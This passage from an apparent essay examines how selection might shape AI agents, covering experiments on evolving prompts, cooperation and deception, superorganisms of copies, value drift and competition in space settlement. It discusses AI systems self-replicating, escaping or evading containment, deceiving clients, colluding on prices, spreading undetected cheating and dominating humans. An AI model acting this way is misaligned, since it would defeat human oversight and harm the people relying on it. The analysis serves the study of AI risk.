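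Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually start to reproduce without human control, as feral animals do. He expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Müller and colleagues warn that any attempt to contain evolving AI that is not completely effective will select for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

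A defence could seem to work and then fail. Suppose, for example, that every escaped program makes 20 copies of itself in each round and then stops running. Defenders delete 96% of the copies of ordinary programs but only 90% of the copies of a rare evasive variant. The number of ordinary programs falls by a fifth each round, while the number of evasive ones doubles. Starting from a million ordinary programs and one evasive program, the total falls for 14 rounds, to about 60,000, and then begins to rise. If defenders instead deleted more than 95% of the copies of every variant, each program would leave fewer than one successor on average, and all variants would eventually die out unless a more evasive one appeared first.

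Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Copying alone may not be enough for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as only marginal cases of it, because the viruses copy themselves without mutating.

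The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they say that human control over the reproduction of AI must be centralised, absolute and complete. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and gives the example of opposition to nuclear power, which left people breathing more smoke from fossil fuels. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but argue that regulators can't apply it until somebody defines measurable thresholds for a system's capacity to evolve.

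### Selection in a simulated market

Most of this debate relies on analogies with animals and older technologies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection directly on AI agents. Each of the three conditions had ten runs, with 20 agents and 25 rounds per run. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

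In every round, all the agents got the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token of text they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the neutral condition there was no money. Two random agents left each round, and their replacements' prompts were based on those of random members of the population.

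The agents had no memory and got no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the market's rules, so no agent could scheme to survive.

| | Errors fined | Text charged for | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per problem, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
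| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Where errors were costly, the prompts came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market where text was costly, one prompt told the agent that "Silence is mandatory". In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from one founder.

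The neutral condition matters because rewriting alone could change the prompts. Accuracy rose there too, to 67%, probably because the rewritten prompts tended to encourage more elaborate answers. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs ($p = 0.117$ after correction for multiple tests), but it means that selection may explain only about half of the rise from 37% to 94%. The gap between 94% and 67% is a better measure of selection ($p = 0.041$). In the market that charged for text, selection worked against this drift, and the gap was larger, with accuracy at 10% compared with 67% ($p = 0.005$). Pilgrim and colleagues could not confirm that selection caused the longer answers in the first market, since 443 tokens was not significantly more than 383.

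The payment rules explain why selection was so fast. In the first market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the start, the average agent lost 215 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. In the second market, an agent broke even if it used 100 tokens. In the last round, the average agent still used 160 tokens and lost 60 units, so the population had probably not finished adapting.

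The second market did not price accuracy, but accuracy collapsed as the agents' text got shorter, because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and text length had a correlation of 0.82. Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. A lineage of copies could lose its loyalty in the same way if the changes that made copies more productive also tended to make them less loyal.

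This result weakens the reassuring claim that people get what they breed for. The experimenters set the prices, so Boudry could reasonably call the experiment domestication, but those prices produced useless calculators that nobody had asked for. The market was unrealistic, though, because its customers paid in full for wrong answers and never stopped buying. Real customers would catch many arithmetic errors, but perhaps fewer errors in work that is hard to check.

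The experiment also bears on the claim in the title of Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The silent calculators had no interests, but they would still have harmed anyone who relied on their answers.

In the study by Pilgrim and colleagues, selection acted on the single agent's prompt, not on groups. Each agent survived or failed on its own balance, the agents never traded or spoke to one another, and no run competed with another. Pilgrim and colleagues describe selection as operating above the level of the individual agent, but they mean that it changes the make-up of a population without any agent intending it, which is true of all selection.

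An experiment on group selection would have to select prompts by how well their group performs, as Muir did with hens. Researchers could pay teams of agents jointly, remove whole teams that went bankrupt, and start new teams with the prompts of successful ones. If these teams came to cooperate better than teams whose members earned and failed separately, selection between groups would be the likely cause.

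### Experiments on cooperation

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents repeatedly play a donor game, in which one player can give up resources so that another gains more. After each of ten generations, half the agents survived, and new agents got advice from the survivors before devising their own strategies. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those that used GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those that used Gemini 1.5.

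Selection acted on single agents here too. The agents knew the rules and could plan, so cooperation may have spread because agents reasoned that it would benefit them. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition, and acknowledged that they could not exclude a bias in how strategies changed between generations. A model that had learned in training to recommend generosity could have become more generous each time it passed on advice, even if generous agents were no more likely to survive.

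The differences between models are more relevant to collectives. The three models played in separate populations, so the experiment produced differences between groups but no selection between them. If groups based on different models had competed for the same resources, the cooperative ones could have outgrown the rest.

Later studies have mostly looked at harmful behaviour. Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent changed during its own life, so this was learning under competition rather than selection in a population. In an experiment by Yingtao Tian (2026), a separate model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. The sellers formed a small collective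 at their customers' expense, but no pair of sellers replaced another. None of these experiments had groups of agents that founded new groups, and selection can't improve the design of a lasting collective unless groups do this.

### Which units do people copy today?

Prompts are the quickest to change, since anyone can edit one in seconds and copy it for free. They are also easy to study, because researchers can read what later prompts inherited from earlier ones.

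In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Drexler, who argues that AI development selects among parameters, designs and training methods, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. Boudry concludes that today's models do not deceive in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wing patterns help it leave descendants, but a chatbot's false statement normally doesn't affect whether anyone copies the chatbot. Boudry adds that developers who notice deception train the next version against it.

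Copies of one model running with the same prompt form a clone, with no heritable differences for selection to act on. Developers also decide whether to keep the model based on the copies' overall performance, so no copy can gain descendants by outdoing the others. This could change if developers trained the next model on records of the best-performing copies. Behaviour that earned one copy high scores, including any undetected cheating, could then spread to every copy of the next model.

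Agents that keep their own notes are less uniform. If users copy an experienced agent together with its notes, differences that arose during its work become heritable. The copies could then compete for users even though they all run the same model.

Developers, like other firms, are also units, and combine people, hardware, money and models. There are few leading developers, so chance plays a large part in which ones last. In the neutral condition of the simulated market, chance alone reduced 20 lineages to fewer than seven. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes their lineages. Borrowing makes companies more alike and so weakens selection between them, much as migration does with groups of animals.

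Selection on one of these units can conflict with selection on another. A developer can keep selling a mediocre model because it has many customers, and a good model can disappear when its developer goes bankrupt. A prompt that produces nonsense can spread for a while because it is profitable, even if it eventually ruins the company that uses it.

### Acting together without selection

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of AI agents had acted together without anyone assigning them to. Such agents form a collective while they act together, but this does not show that selection favoured them. Selection for coordination would require agents or groups that coordinate to leave more copies than others, and those copies to inherit the tendency.

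If all the agents in such a group run the same model with the same prompt, those that join in do not differ heritably from those that don't. Copying only the agents that join in would therefore make the next generation no more cooperative than copying the others would. The tendency to cooperate may have come from training, for example because the model learned from human examples of teamwork or because cooperation helped with other tasks.

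Coordination could come under selection later, depending on how developers respond to it. If groups of agents that coordinate do better work, and developers train the next model on their records, the tendency to coordinate will probably grow. If developers see unassigned coordination as a fault and train against it, the tendency should shrink, or at least become harder to see. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing successive models on the same task, using a version without the selective training as a control.

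### People and AI as one unit

The unit of selection could also include people. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that people and AI may come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on the combination. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, an account by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, they compare this to the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell, but describe the idea as speculative.

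Müller and colleagues also warn of a "major transition", but by this they mean AI replacing or dominating humans, which it could do without forming any larger whole. An earlier article by Rainey, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), distinguishes transitions in individuality from major transitions in the wider sense, which evolving AI could bring about even if every AI system competed alone.

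Under Rainey's demanding conditions, a composite individual must vary, reproduce as a whole and pass on its organisation. Composites of people and AI already vary, because people use AI in different ways. But when people have children, their AI assistants do not reproduce with them. The children later choose from the assistants that companies are selling. A company can also replace the assistants of millions of users overnight, which removes many of the differences between composites.

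Rainey (2023) considers what would happen if parents passed copies of their own AI devices to their children. Families with helpful devices might then have more descendants, and human and machine would be inherited together, as a cell and its mitochondria are. The device's success would also depend on the family's.

Whether a device can keep spreading when it lowers its users' fertility therefore depends heavily on how people get it. Suppose that an AI companion causes its users to have a fifth fewer children than other people. If children could get it only from their parents, the share of people using it would fall from a half to about a tenth in ten generations. If users could recommend it to their friends, it could keep spreading despite the lower birth rate. A company that sells companions doesn't need its customers to have children, as long as it can find new customers.

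The partners also change at very different speeds. If developers replaced assistants every six months, about 50 versions would pass in a human generation of 25 years. Selection among families could hardly keep up with those changes unless families controlled the updates or the updates stopped.

Companies may be more plausible composites than families. They already combine staff, procedures and AI systems, and some found branches within a few years. Because a new branch can inherit the software exactly but not the staff, selection among such companies would improve the software faster than the human contribution, and could favour companies that needed fewer people. According to a release on the science news service idw, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship between people and AI. Laws on who may copy, inherit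 or update an AI system would be part of this, because they would determine whether a person and an assistant could reproduce as a unit.

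## Would the winners keep anything that people value?

Selection favours whatever survives and multiplies, but people also value friendship, music and play. They want the weak to be protected from harm, and most would see little point in a universe where nobody was conscious. The agents that win in the long run, whether separate minds or superorganisms, might keep none of this. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, that would show it was fitter, but the outcome would still be bad.

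Bostrom argues that evolution's record of producing creatures that think, feel and cooperate is weak evidence that it will keep doing so. If life died out before producing any observers on 99.9% of the planets where it began, the observers on the remaining planets would still look back on billions of years of progress. Even a trend that was bound to happen up to now might not continue.

### Agents that enjoy themselves

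Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they are conscious and spend some of their resources on things they enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, art and sport. Their rivals spend everything on growth. Suppose both kinds start with equal wealth and earn a 2% return each year. If the eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of that income on enjoyment, their wealth grows by only 1.8% a year, and their share of all wealth falls to 12% after 1,000 years and about 0.3% after 3,000.

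Bostrom imagines this process ending in a world of endless, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He thinks such a world would have lost most of what makes life worth living, even if the workers were conscious. In his other scenario, where minds outsource one faculty after another until no whole mind is left, consciousness might disappear as well.

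Bostrom argues that the hobbies and holidays people enjoy today do not rule this out, because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their desires do not fit their present environment. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as they could, and hardly anyone does. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which is possible only because people reproduce slowly and want few children. Minds that run as software could copy themselves in days or less, and those that wanted to would soon outnumber the rest.

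The argument assumes that enjoyment lowers output. Where rest makes people work better, selection will preserve some rest, but only enough to keep them productive. Shulman's method of restarting copies from a rested state would remove even this reason for time off. But selection could also favour workers who like their work, as Hanson expects it to among emulations, so a worker who never stops might be content. Bostrom's objection would still apply, since a life spent contentedly doing arithmetic contains little of what people now value.

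### Would play survive as display?

People danced and told jokes long before they were rich, so disequilibrium cannot fully explain such behaviour. Biologists often explain it as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a huge tail, for example, so the tail is reliable evidence of health. If future agents also had to prove their quality to one another, wit and music might survive as ways of doing so.

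Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying need no mates. Agents may also find ways to prove their quality that use fewer resources. A bank, for example, judges a customer's wealth by statements and ownership certificates much more than by the customer's watch. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most display unnecessary. Finally, some displays have no value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for status by destroying accumulated wealth in public.

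Display is even less useful inside a team of copies, since each copy already knows what the others are like. The team might still need to impress other teams, as states do with parades and monuments, but a parade can impress a foreign general even if the soldiers in it don't enjoy it.

### Four ways for good values to lose

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, separated several problems that people often run together.

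Carlsmith thinks human labour will almost certainly stop being competitive once AI can do everything people can, but human values could survive that. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents direct it according to their values and the children benefit. People who owned AI systems could direct the systems' work in the same way.

Another possible handicap is the extra work of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their owners want. Some aims may be harder to build in than others. Clicks are easier to measure than human flourishing, so a company that wants clicks may get a capable system sooner than one that wants people to flourish. Technical progress could remove this handicap.

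Competition can also leave everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Since all sides would gain from a binding agreement, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they will often reach one, especially with better technology for making commitments.

The hardest case is when good values are themselves a handicap. Carlsmith's example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would agree to a treaty against waste, because it would want to save material for paperclips. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. No treaty could tempt it, because consuming the galaxy is what it wants. Late in the talk, Carlsmith regretted the name, which makes such agents sound like vermin,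 and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

Less exotic rivals could have smaller advantages of the same kind. An agent that refuses to lie or exploit others has fewer strategies to choose from. One that stops to consider whether a plan is right may act too late, and one that protects frail human bodies has more to defend.

Carlsmith concedes that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose a rival's values so that the rival wins. Nobody knows whether competition would ever produce a true locust, but he sees pressure in that direction, because agents may gain an advantage if they come to want money or power for its own sake. There is also no single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and a locust might likewise win only under some conditions.

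### Growing first and enjoying later

The main reply to Bostrom is that an agent can postpone its enjoyment. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that humans control 99% of resources and an AI system with alien aims controls 1%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI uses to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with equal resources has a similar strategy that works as well. Humans could then form 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end with the same share as the AI, so humans would keep 99% and could decide later what to do with it.

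In the wealth example, eudaemonic owners who reinvested everything for 1,000 years would still hold half the wealth. If they spent a hundredth of their income on enjoyment, rather than a tenth, they would hold 45% after 1,000 years, and a hundredth of a much larger income could buy more enjoyment than a tenth of their original income.

Christiano's earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), argues that selection favours patience. Investors who can wait grow richer than those who spend, and people who care about the distant future have more reason to raise children who share their values. After a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential agents would be those that had cared from the start about what would happen in a thousand years. Christiano thinks people's wishes are more altruistic for the distant future than for next week, so he expects the future to be more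 altruistic than the present. He also thinks altruists would create most of the value even if they had only 1% of the resources, because selfish people have little reason to fill the universe with happy strangers.

This reply accepts part of Bostrom's argument, since agents who insist on enjoying most of their income now still lose. It also needs an explanation of why patient altruists have not won already. Christiano offers two. Animals, including humans, mostly follow drives and habits and rarely plan far ahead, and they cannot pass on their values reliably because children form their own. Organisations have the same difficulty, since a foundation has to hire new staff, whose values gradually pull it back towards those of the general population. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young craftsmen and fully spent only after 200 years. The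 two funds held about $6.5 million in 1990, but their managers had long since stopped lending mainly to young craftsmen.

A superorganism made of exact copies fits Christiano's argument better than any person or foundation. It can staff itself with minds that share its founder's aims. Its members can work without reward for centuries if they care only that some later copy will enjoy the result. Separate individuals would find this harder, because each would suspect the others of spending early. If growing first and enjoying later is a winning strategy, superorganisms should be unusually good at it, whether their aims are generous or terrible.

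### When does later come?

At some point the patient agent has to stop growing and start enjoying what it has. If its rivals are still competing then, its share begins to fall. If competition never ends, the agent never reaches that point and behaves forever as if it cared only about growth. The reply therefore works only if competition eventually stops, or if agents can keep what they have using few resources. It might be enough for distant settlements in space to be much easier to defend than to attack.

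Waiting also gives values time to change. An agent that plans to enjoy its wealth later must make sure its successors will still want the same things. Carlsmith points out that agents who don't mind what their successors value need not spend resources on this.

Suppose two lineages start with the same size and values. One tests the values of every new version, and so grows 0.5% less per generation. The other does no tests, and in each generation 1% of the members that still have the original values lose them. After 500 generations, the lineage that tests is only 8% as large as the other, but all of its members have the original values, compared with fewer than 1% in the other lineage. Testing therefore leaves about 12 times as many agents with the original values, so anyone who holds those values should choose to test. Even then, most resources end up with agents who want something else.

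Even this result could change, because carelessness can drift too. Some of the careless lineage's descendants might come to care about preserving whatever values they then had, and start testing. If testing takes few resources, it would put them at little disadvantage, so drift might slow once agents understood it well.

Christiano lists other ways in which copying a rival's strategy could fail:

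- A small faction could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and a majority that wants the world to survive cannot credibly make the same threat.
- An AI system could release an engineered plague, which would harm humans but not the AI.
- A simple ideology might be easier to spread than a subtle one, so its supporters could gain influence through persuasion in a way that others could not copy.
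- If an AI system devoted all its resources to the long run and humans devoted only a tenth of theirs, its share of long-run influence might rise from 1% to about 10%.

Christiano still considers the assumption accurate enough to plan with, partly because a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. Wei Dai, who argued that AGI would favour larger organisations, was less confident in his replies to Christiano. He wrote that people make mistakes about their own long-term interests, and that an AI system that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one pursuing a clear goal of its own. He added that even one early loss of influence could eliminate much of the future's potential value.

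*Should we expect the future to be good* also criticises Christiano's 2013 argument. It questions whether people with values like ours will have outsized influence, and whether they would make the future go well if they did. It concludes that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future, because too many unknown factors will interact to shape it. That uncertainty is a reason to distrust confident pessimism as well as confident optimism.

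Christiano is also concerned that institutions might pursue agendas of their own. He thinks companies are not yet a serious danger of this kind, because most of the influence that a company of 10,000 people gains goes back to its employees and shareholders as wages and dividends. A company with no outside owners, staffed by copies that wanted no pay, would keep all the influence it gained. Its aims would matter much more than a present-day company's do.

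The other concern is that some agents could have aims that are easier to write down and combine. They could agree on a joint goal and pursue it together, while humans would first have to settle who governs the shared wealth. Humans could reduce this disadvantage by dividing the proceeds fairly, or by holding a lottery whose winner decides how to use everyone's contribution. Christiano doubts that groups of humans with explicit shared values will gain a large advantage over other people in this way, but copies that start with the same aims might.

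### Did competition make people kind?

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition produced human values, and so disputes the premise that it strips values away. Groups could defeat individuals who fought alone. Affection holds such groups together, anger leads members to punish those who cheat, and envy leads them to resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Play and curiosity help a learning animal explore. Many other animals have versions of these drives. Cultures then added ideas such as honour, justice and, later, liberalism, which helped larger groups of strangers work together.

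Species can remain diverse under harsh competition. Plankton live close to the Malthusian limit in water that offers few obvious niches, yet they include a great many species. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for the others, so no species can be best at everything. When one species becomes very common, selection also favours others that specialise against it, which is a form of what biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

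Millidge expects AI systems to evolve similar values only under certain conditions. They must be able to gain from trade, communicate, remember one another and meet repeatedly. They must also have roughly equal power. Suppose that two agents each gain 3 per meeting by cooperating. If one cheats, it gains 5 once, but the other retaliates and the cheat gets only 1 in every later meeting. If $q$ is the chance of meeting again after each encounter, cooperation pays when

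$$3 > 5(1-q) + q,$$

which requires $q$ to be above one half. Now suppose that the victim is too weak to retaliate, so the stronger agent can take 4 every time. Cheating then pays more than cooperation however often they meet.

The main weakness of Millidge's argument as a source of comfort for humans is that people became kind mostly towards those who could help or hurt them. For example, people crowded hens into cages where the birds often killed one another. Future AI systems could likewise be affectionate and fair with one another but treat people as people have treated hens.

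Millidge recognises the problem of unequal power, but notes that the strongest agent may still be weaker than all the others combined, so a coalition could restrain it. That would protect people if they belonged to the coalition and had something to contribute. Bostrom suggests that if a war broke out while alliances were still forming, some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way onto the winning side. They might then be safe permanently if advanced minds could make commitments they were unable to break.

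Useful cooperation may also fall short of friendship. An ally who cooperates only for the benefits will leave when the benefits end. Millidge regards rules such as "do not steal" as shortcuts for agents that cannot calculate the consequences of every theft, whereas agents with enough computing power could do the calculation each time. He thinks they might still have something like a civilisation, but without values in the moral philosophers' sense.

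Using human values as evidence that competition creates good values is also biased, because the people judging those values acquired them through the same process. If evolution had given them quite different values, they would probably have approved of those instead.

Millidge also expects AI systems to coordinate so easily that many may join into "super-minds". A mind that is free to refuse will want some say in what the super-mind does, so a super-mind that grows by recruiting has to offer aims that many others can accept. He hopes this will favour something like "mind liberalism". But a superorganism that grows by copying itself can keep whatever aims it started with, because it does not have to recruit anyone. Selection inside a collective could also undo good aims. Millidge warns of "mind cancer", in which some members start to multiply for their own benefit, and compares alignment to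 the body's defences against tumours.

### Descendants who want descendants

*On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021) predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. Humans have a jumble of desires that used to lead to surviving children. An agent that wanted descendants directly could work out how to get them even if the world changed and those desires stopped having that effect. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

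He thinks it applies to both biological and artificial descendants, and that it would make little difference if whole communities or work teams reproduced as units. Their members would come to value the reproduction of the team and its parts. On this view, even if collectives won out over individuals, art and leisure would survive only if they helped the team to multiply.

Hanson also warns against mistaking popularity for evolutionary success. Suppose you get more people to use the colour purple, but you and others like you leave few descendants. Purple will spread for a while and then lose its supporters. Similarly, if someone builds a bridge for everyone's benefit and has fewer descendants as a result, such generosity becomes rarer in later generations.

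Christiano's patient altruists would avoid this trap by looking after their own lineage first. They would behave just like Hanson's descendants during the competition and differ only in what they did after winning. Selection cannot favour either group while they behave identically. But Hanson's agents would have less to check, because they would accept a wider range of successors. The number of altruists who survived would therefore depend heavily on how much effort it took to preserve values.

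Hanson accepts that descendants will change. He sees no escape except to stop or nearly stop evolution, under a strong government covering the whole civilisation. He thinks the resulting stagnation would risk decay and is not worth it. In a note added the same day, he allows that there may be several stable outcomes, and that maximising reproduction might also serve other values in some of them. He expects such an outcome to be hard to maintain.

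Christiano is inclined to accept that later generations will replace his values with their own, as past generations have done. He notes that a sixteenth-century nobleman with firm views about the future would have had little hope of seeing them carried out. Few people now regret that. Ordinary change between generations worries Christiano about a tenth as much as other kinds of drift in values. He is less willing to welcome values that come from genetic engineering or some equally unfamiliar process. The nobleman's successors still had human bodies and feelings, but the descendants Hanson describes could differ from us far more than we differ from the nobleman.

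Even a world of locusts, agents that care only about growth, might contain some things people value. Carlsmith observes that locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would be full of consciousness, but nobody knows whether all such minds are conscious. He is less sure that the locusts would feel pleasure, and even less sure that they would be kind to the weak. He suggests that their world might resemble nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying, but he thinks it could plausibly be much worse.

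### The worth of a superorganism's cooperation

The members of a superorganism of copies might be perfectly loyal, each ready to die for the others. People admire a soldier's sacrifice largely because the soldier wanted to live. A copy that doesn't mind being deleted gives up nothing it cares about, so its readiness to die isn't evidence of a similar virtue.

Bostrom notes that people usually value companies and states only for what they do for someone. Most people do not think a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel, and they close one without guilt when it benefits nobody. They see body parts the same way, and do not think a surgeon wrongs brain tissue by removing it to help the patient. If this view is right, a superorganism's cooperation is valuable only when it makes life better for its members, the superorganism itself or someone outside it.

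The whole matters most if its members are joined closely enough to share a single experience. A liver cell has no experiences of its own, but this doesn't make the body less valuable, because the cell supports a person who does. The same could be true of the merged minds that Sotala and Valpola describe. Even then, it is unclear whether one vast mind would be worth as much as the billions of separate minds it replaced, and people who value friendship or disagreement have reason to think that something would be missing.

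Copies that only exchange messages are more like a company's staff, so whether their lives contain anything people value depends on what each copy experiences. In the example of the surgeon who sleeps well once and whose copies each perform one operation, each copy, if conscious, remembers a full life, spends a few absorbing hours at work and stops existing before it gets tired or goes home. Someone who cares only about pleasure might think a million such copies an excellent arrangement, but someone who cares about raising children, keeping friends or growing wiser would find almost nothing in it. If the copies are not conscious, their work may still help the hospital's patients, but a world made up only of such copies would have no patients who could benefit.

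Independent minds do not necessarily fare better. At the Malthusian limit, each might work every hour just to pay for its hardware, without leisure or companions. A superorganism whose copies refused to bid against one another could keep a surplus and spend some of it on giving them longer, more varied lives. But it would have to want to do this, and it would lose ground to any rival superorganism that spent the same surplus on growth.

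## Does selection continue when civilisations spread through space?

A lineage that spends part of its income on good lives loses ground only to rivals that can reach the same resources. Between stars, distance limits how soon a rival can arrive and how quickly members of a collective can consult one another. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a question and its answer take more than eight years. A colony 500 light years from its capital would wait at least a thousand years for a reply to a request for permission.

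Colonies that waited that long would fall behind neighbours that made their own decisions. A collective whose members must agree before acting therefore tends to break up as it spreads. Its parts differ, reproduce and pass on their habits, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Even slow contact eventually ends. Sandberg (2018) assumes in *Space races* that the accelerating expansion of the universe will cut distant groups of galaxies off from one another within about 100 billion years.

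Hanson (2008) thinks our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In biology, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but they compete on larger scales. Ten years earlier, he had worked out what might happen if colonists in space competed in the same way.

### A race between seeds

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists that has been spreading for long enough that selection determines behaviour at its edge. Craft that he calls seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Colonists choose how long to stay, how far and fast their seeds fly, and how well the seeds resist dust and cosmic rays. The lineages at the leading edge are those whose choices solve this problem:

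$$\max_{x,\,T,\,v,\,h}\ \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{subject to}\quad G=\frac{R(T-x/v)}{C(v,h)\,A(x,v,h)}\ \ge\ 1$$

- $x$ is the distance a seed flies, and $T$ is the time from one landing to the next.
- $v$ is the seed's speed, and $h$ is its hardness, meaning its resistance to damage.
- $R$ is what the colony has available for seeds after growing for a time $T-x/v$.
- $C$ is the cost of one seed.
- $A$ is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight.
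- $G$ is the number of surviving seeds per colony.

Hanson's first result is that $G$ equals 1 at the leading edge, so on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony. If two regularly survived, a lineage could pull ahead by having its seeds leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, even if only one then survived.

For example, suppose a new colony takes 50 years to be able to build its first seed. The number it can build then doubles every 10 years until it reaches 1,024, and every 40 years after that. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds fail every 10 light years.

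| Seeds launched | Flight that leaves one survivor | Years between landings | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 light years | 80 | 12.5% of light speed |
| 32 | 50 light years | 200 | 25.0% |
| 1,024 | 100 light years | 350 | 28.6% |
| 2,048 | 110 light years | 410 | 26.8% |
| 32,768 | 150 light years | 650 | 23.1% |

The best time to launch is when local growth slows. Hanson finds the same for seeds that fail at a constant rate per unit of distance. A colony that kept half its resources for its own pleasure could launch only 512 seeds. Its frontier would move at 27.3% of light speed, and after a million years its descendants would be about 13,000 light years behind.

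Colonists who fall behind by bad luck will hurry after the frontier if they keep their ancestors' preferences, instead of staying to build anything lasting. Hanson compares the wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and ignore resources that yield benefits slowly, such as most of a star's light and mass. They leave behind few inhabitants and much unused matter. Hanson suggests that such a wave could have passed our part of the galaxy long ago without astronomers noticing anything odd.

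The model assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate and that colonies are free to act on them. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive gets each one. Hanson ignores differences in the cost of defending an oasis, and says that he has not properly modelled slower waves of colonists with other preferences. A second wave of more patient settlers, moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would cover less than half the volume, but it could live on everything the first wave had left and so end up with most of the energy.

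Hanson treats each colony as one decision-maker, so his model can't show whether colonies of copies would beat colonies of independent minds. But it does suggest that colonies of copies would have an easier start. If a colony grows from a seed carrying one mind to copy, its members begin with a relatedness of 1, like the cells of most animal bodies, so they need not waste resources fighting each other. Selection at the frontier might then favour collectives about the size of a star system, even while distance broke up larger ones.

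### Growth against the speed of light

Colonists who expand in all directions at light speed for $t$ years can reach a volume proportional to $t^3$. That volume grows at a yearly rate of $3/t$, or 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Unchecked copying grows a population at a constant percentage rate, which always eventually exceeds the growth rate of the volume. A population growing at 2% a year starts growing faster than the volume after 150 years. One that doubles every month does so after about four months, long before any ship could reach another star.

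Bostrom uses this comparison to argue that settling space would not keep incomes above subsistence. Most settlers would also live far from any new resources. After ten thousand years of expansion at light speed, only 3% of the settled volume would have been reached in the last century. Settlers in the rest would have to live on what their own systems contained, and the Malthusian limit would return wherever they copied themselves freely.

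Residents could avoid this by limiting their own numbers. A single lineage that owned a star system could agree to do so more easily than a million competing lineages could. But its restraint would last only if the system were safe from takeover by neighbours who had not limited their numbers.

### What patience costs

Shulman argued in 2012 that a coloniser with good values can spread almost as fast as colonisers that care only about growth, which he called "Locusts", a term Carlsmith later used too. The coloniser with good values behaves like a Locust until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can, and only then starts creating happy lives. The only extra thing it has to carry is an instruction to make that switch.

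A probe needs fuel, machinery, an AI and an enormous store of technical information with or without the instruction. Shulman guesses that the instruction would add about a billionth to the stored data. Data might be a small part of the probe's mass, so the addition might slow the journey by a trillionth. After the rival had travelled ten billion light years, the patient coloniser would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

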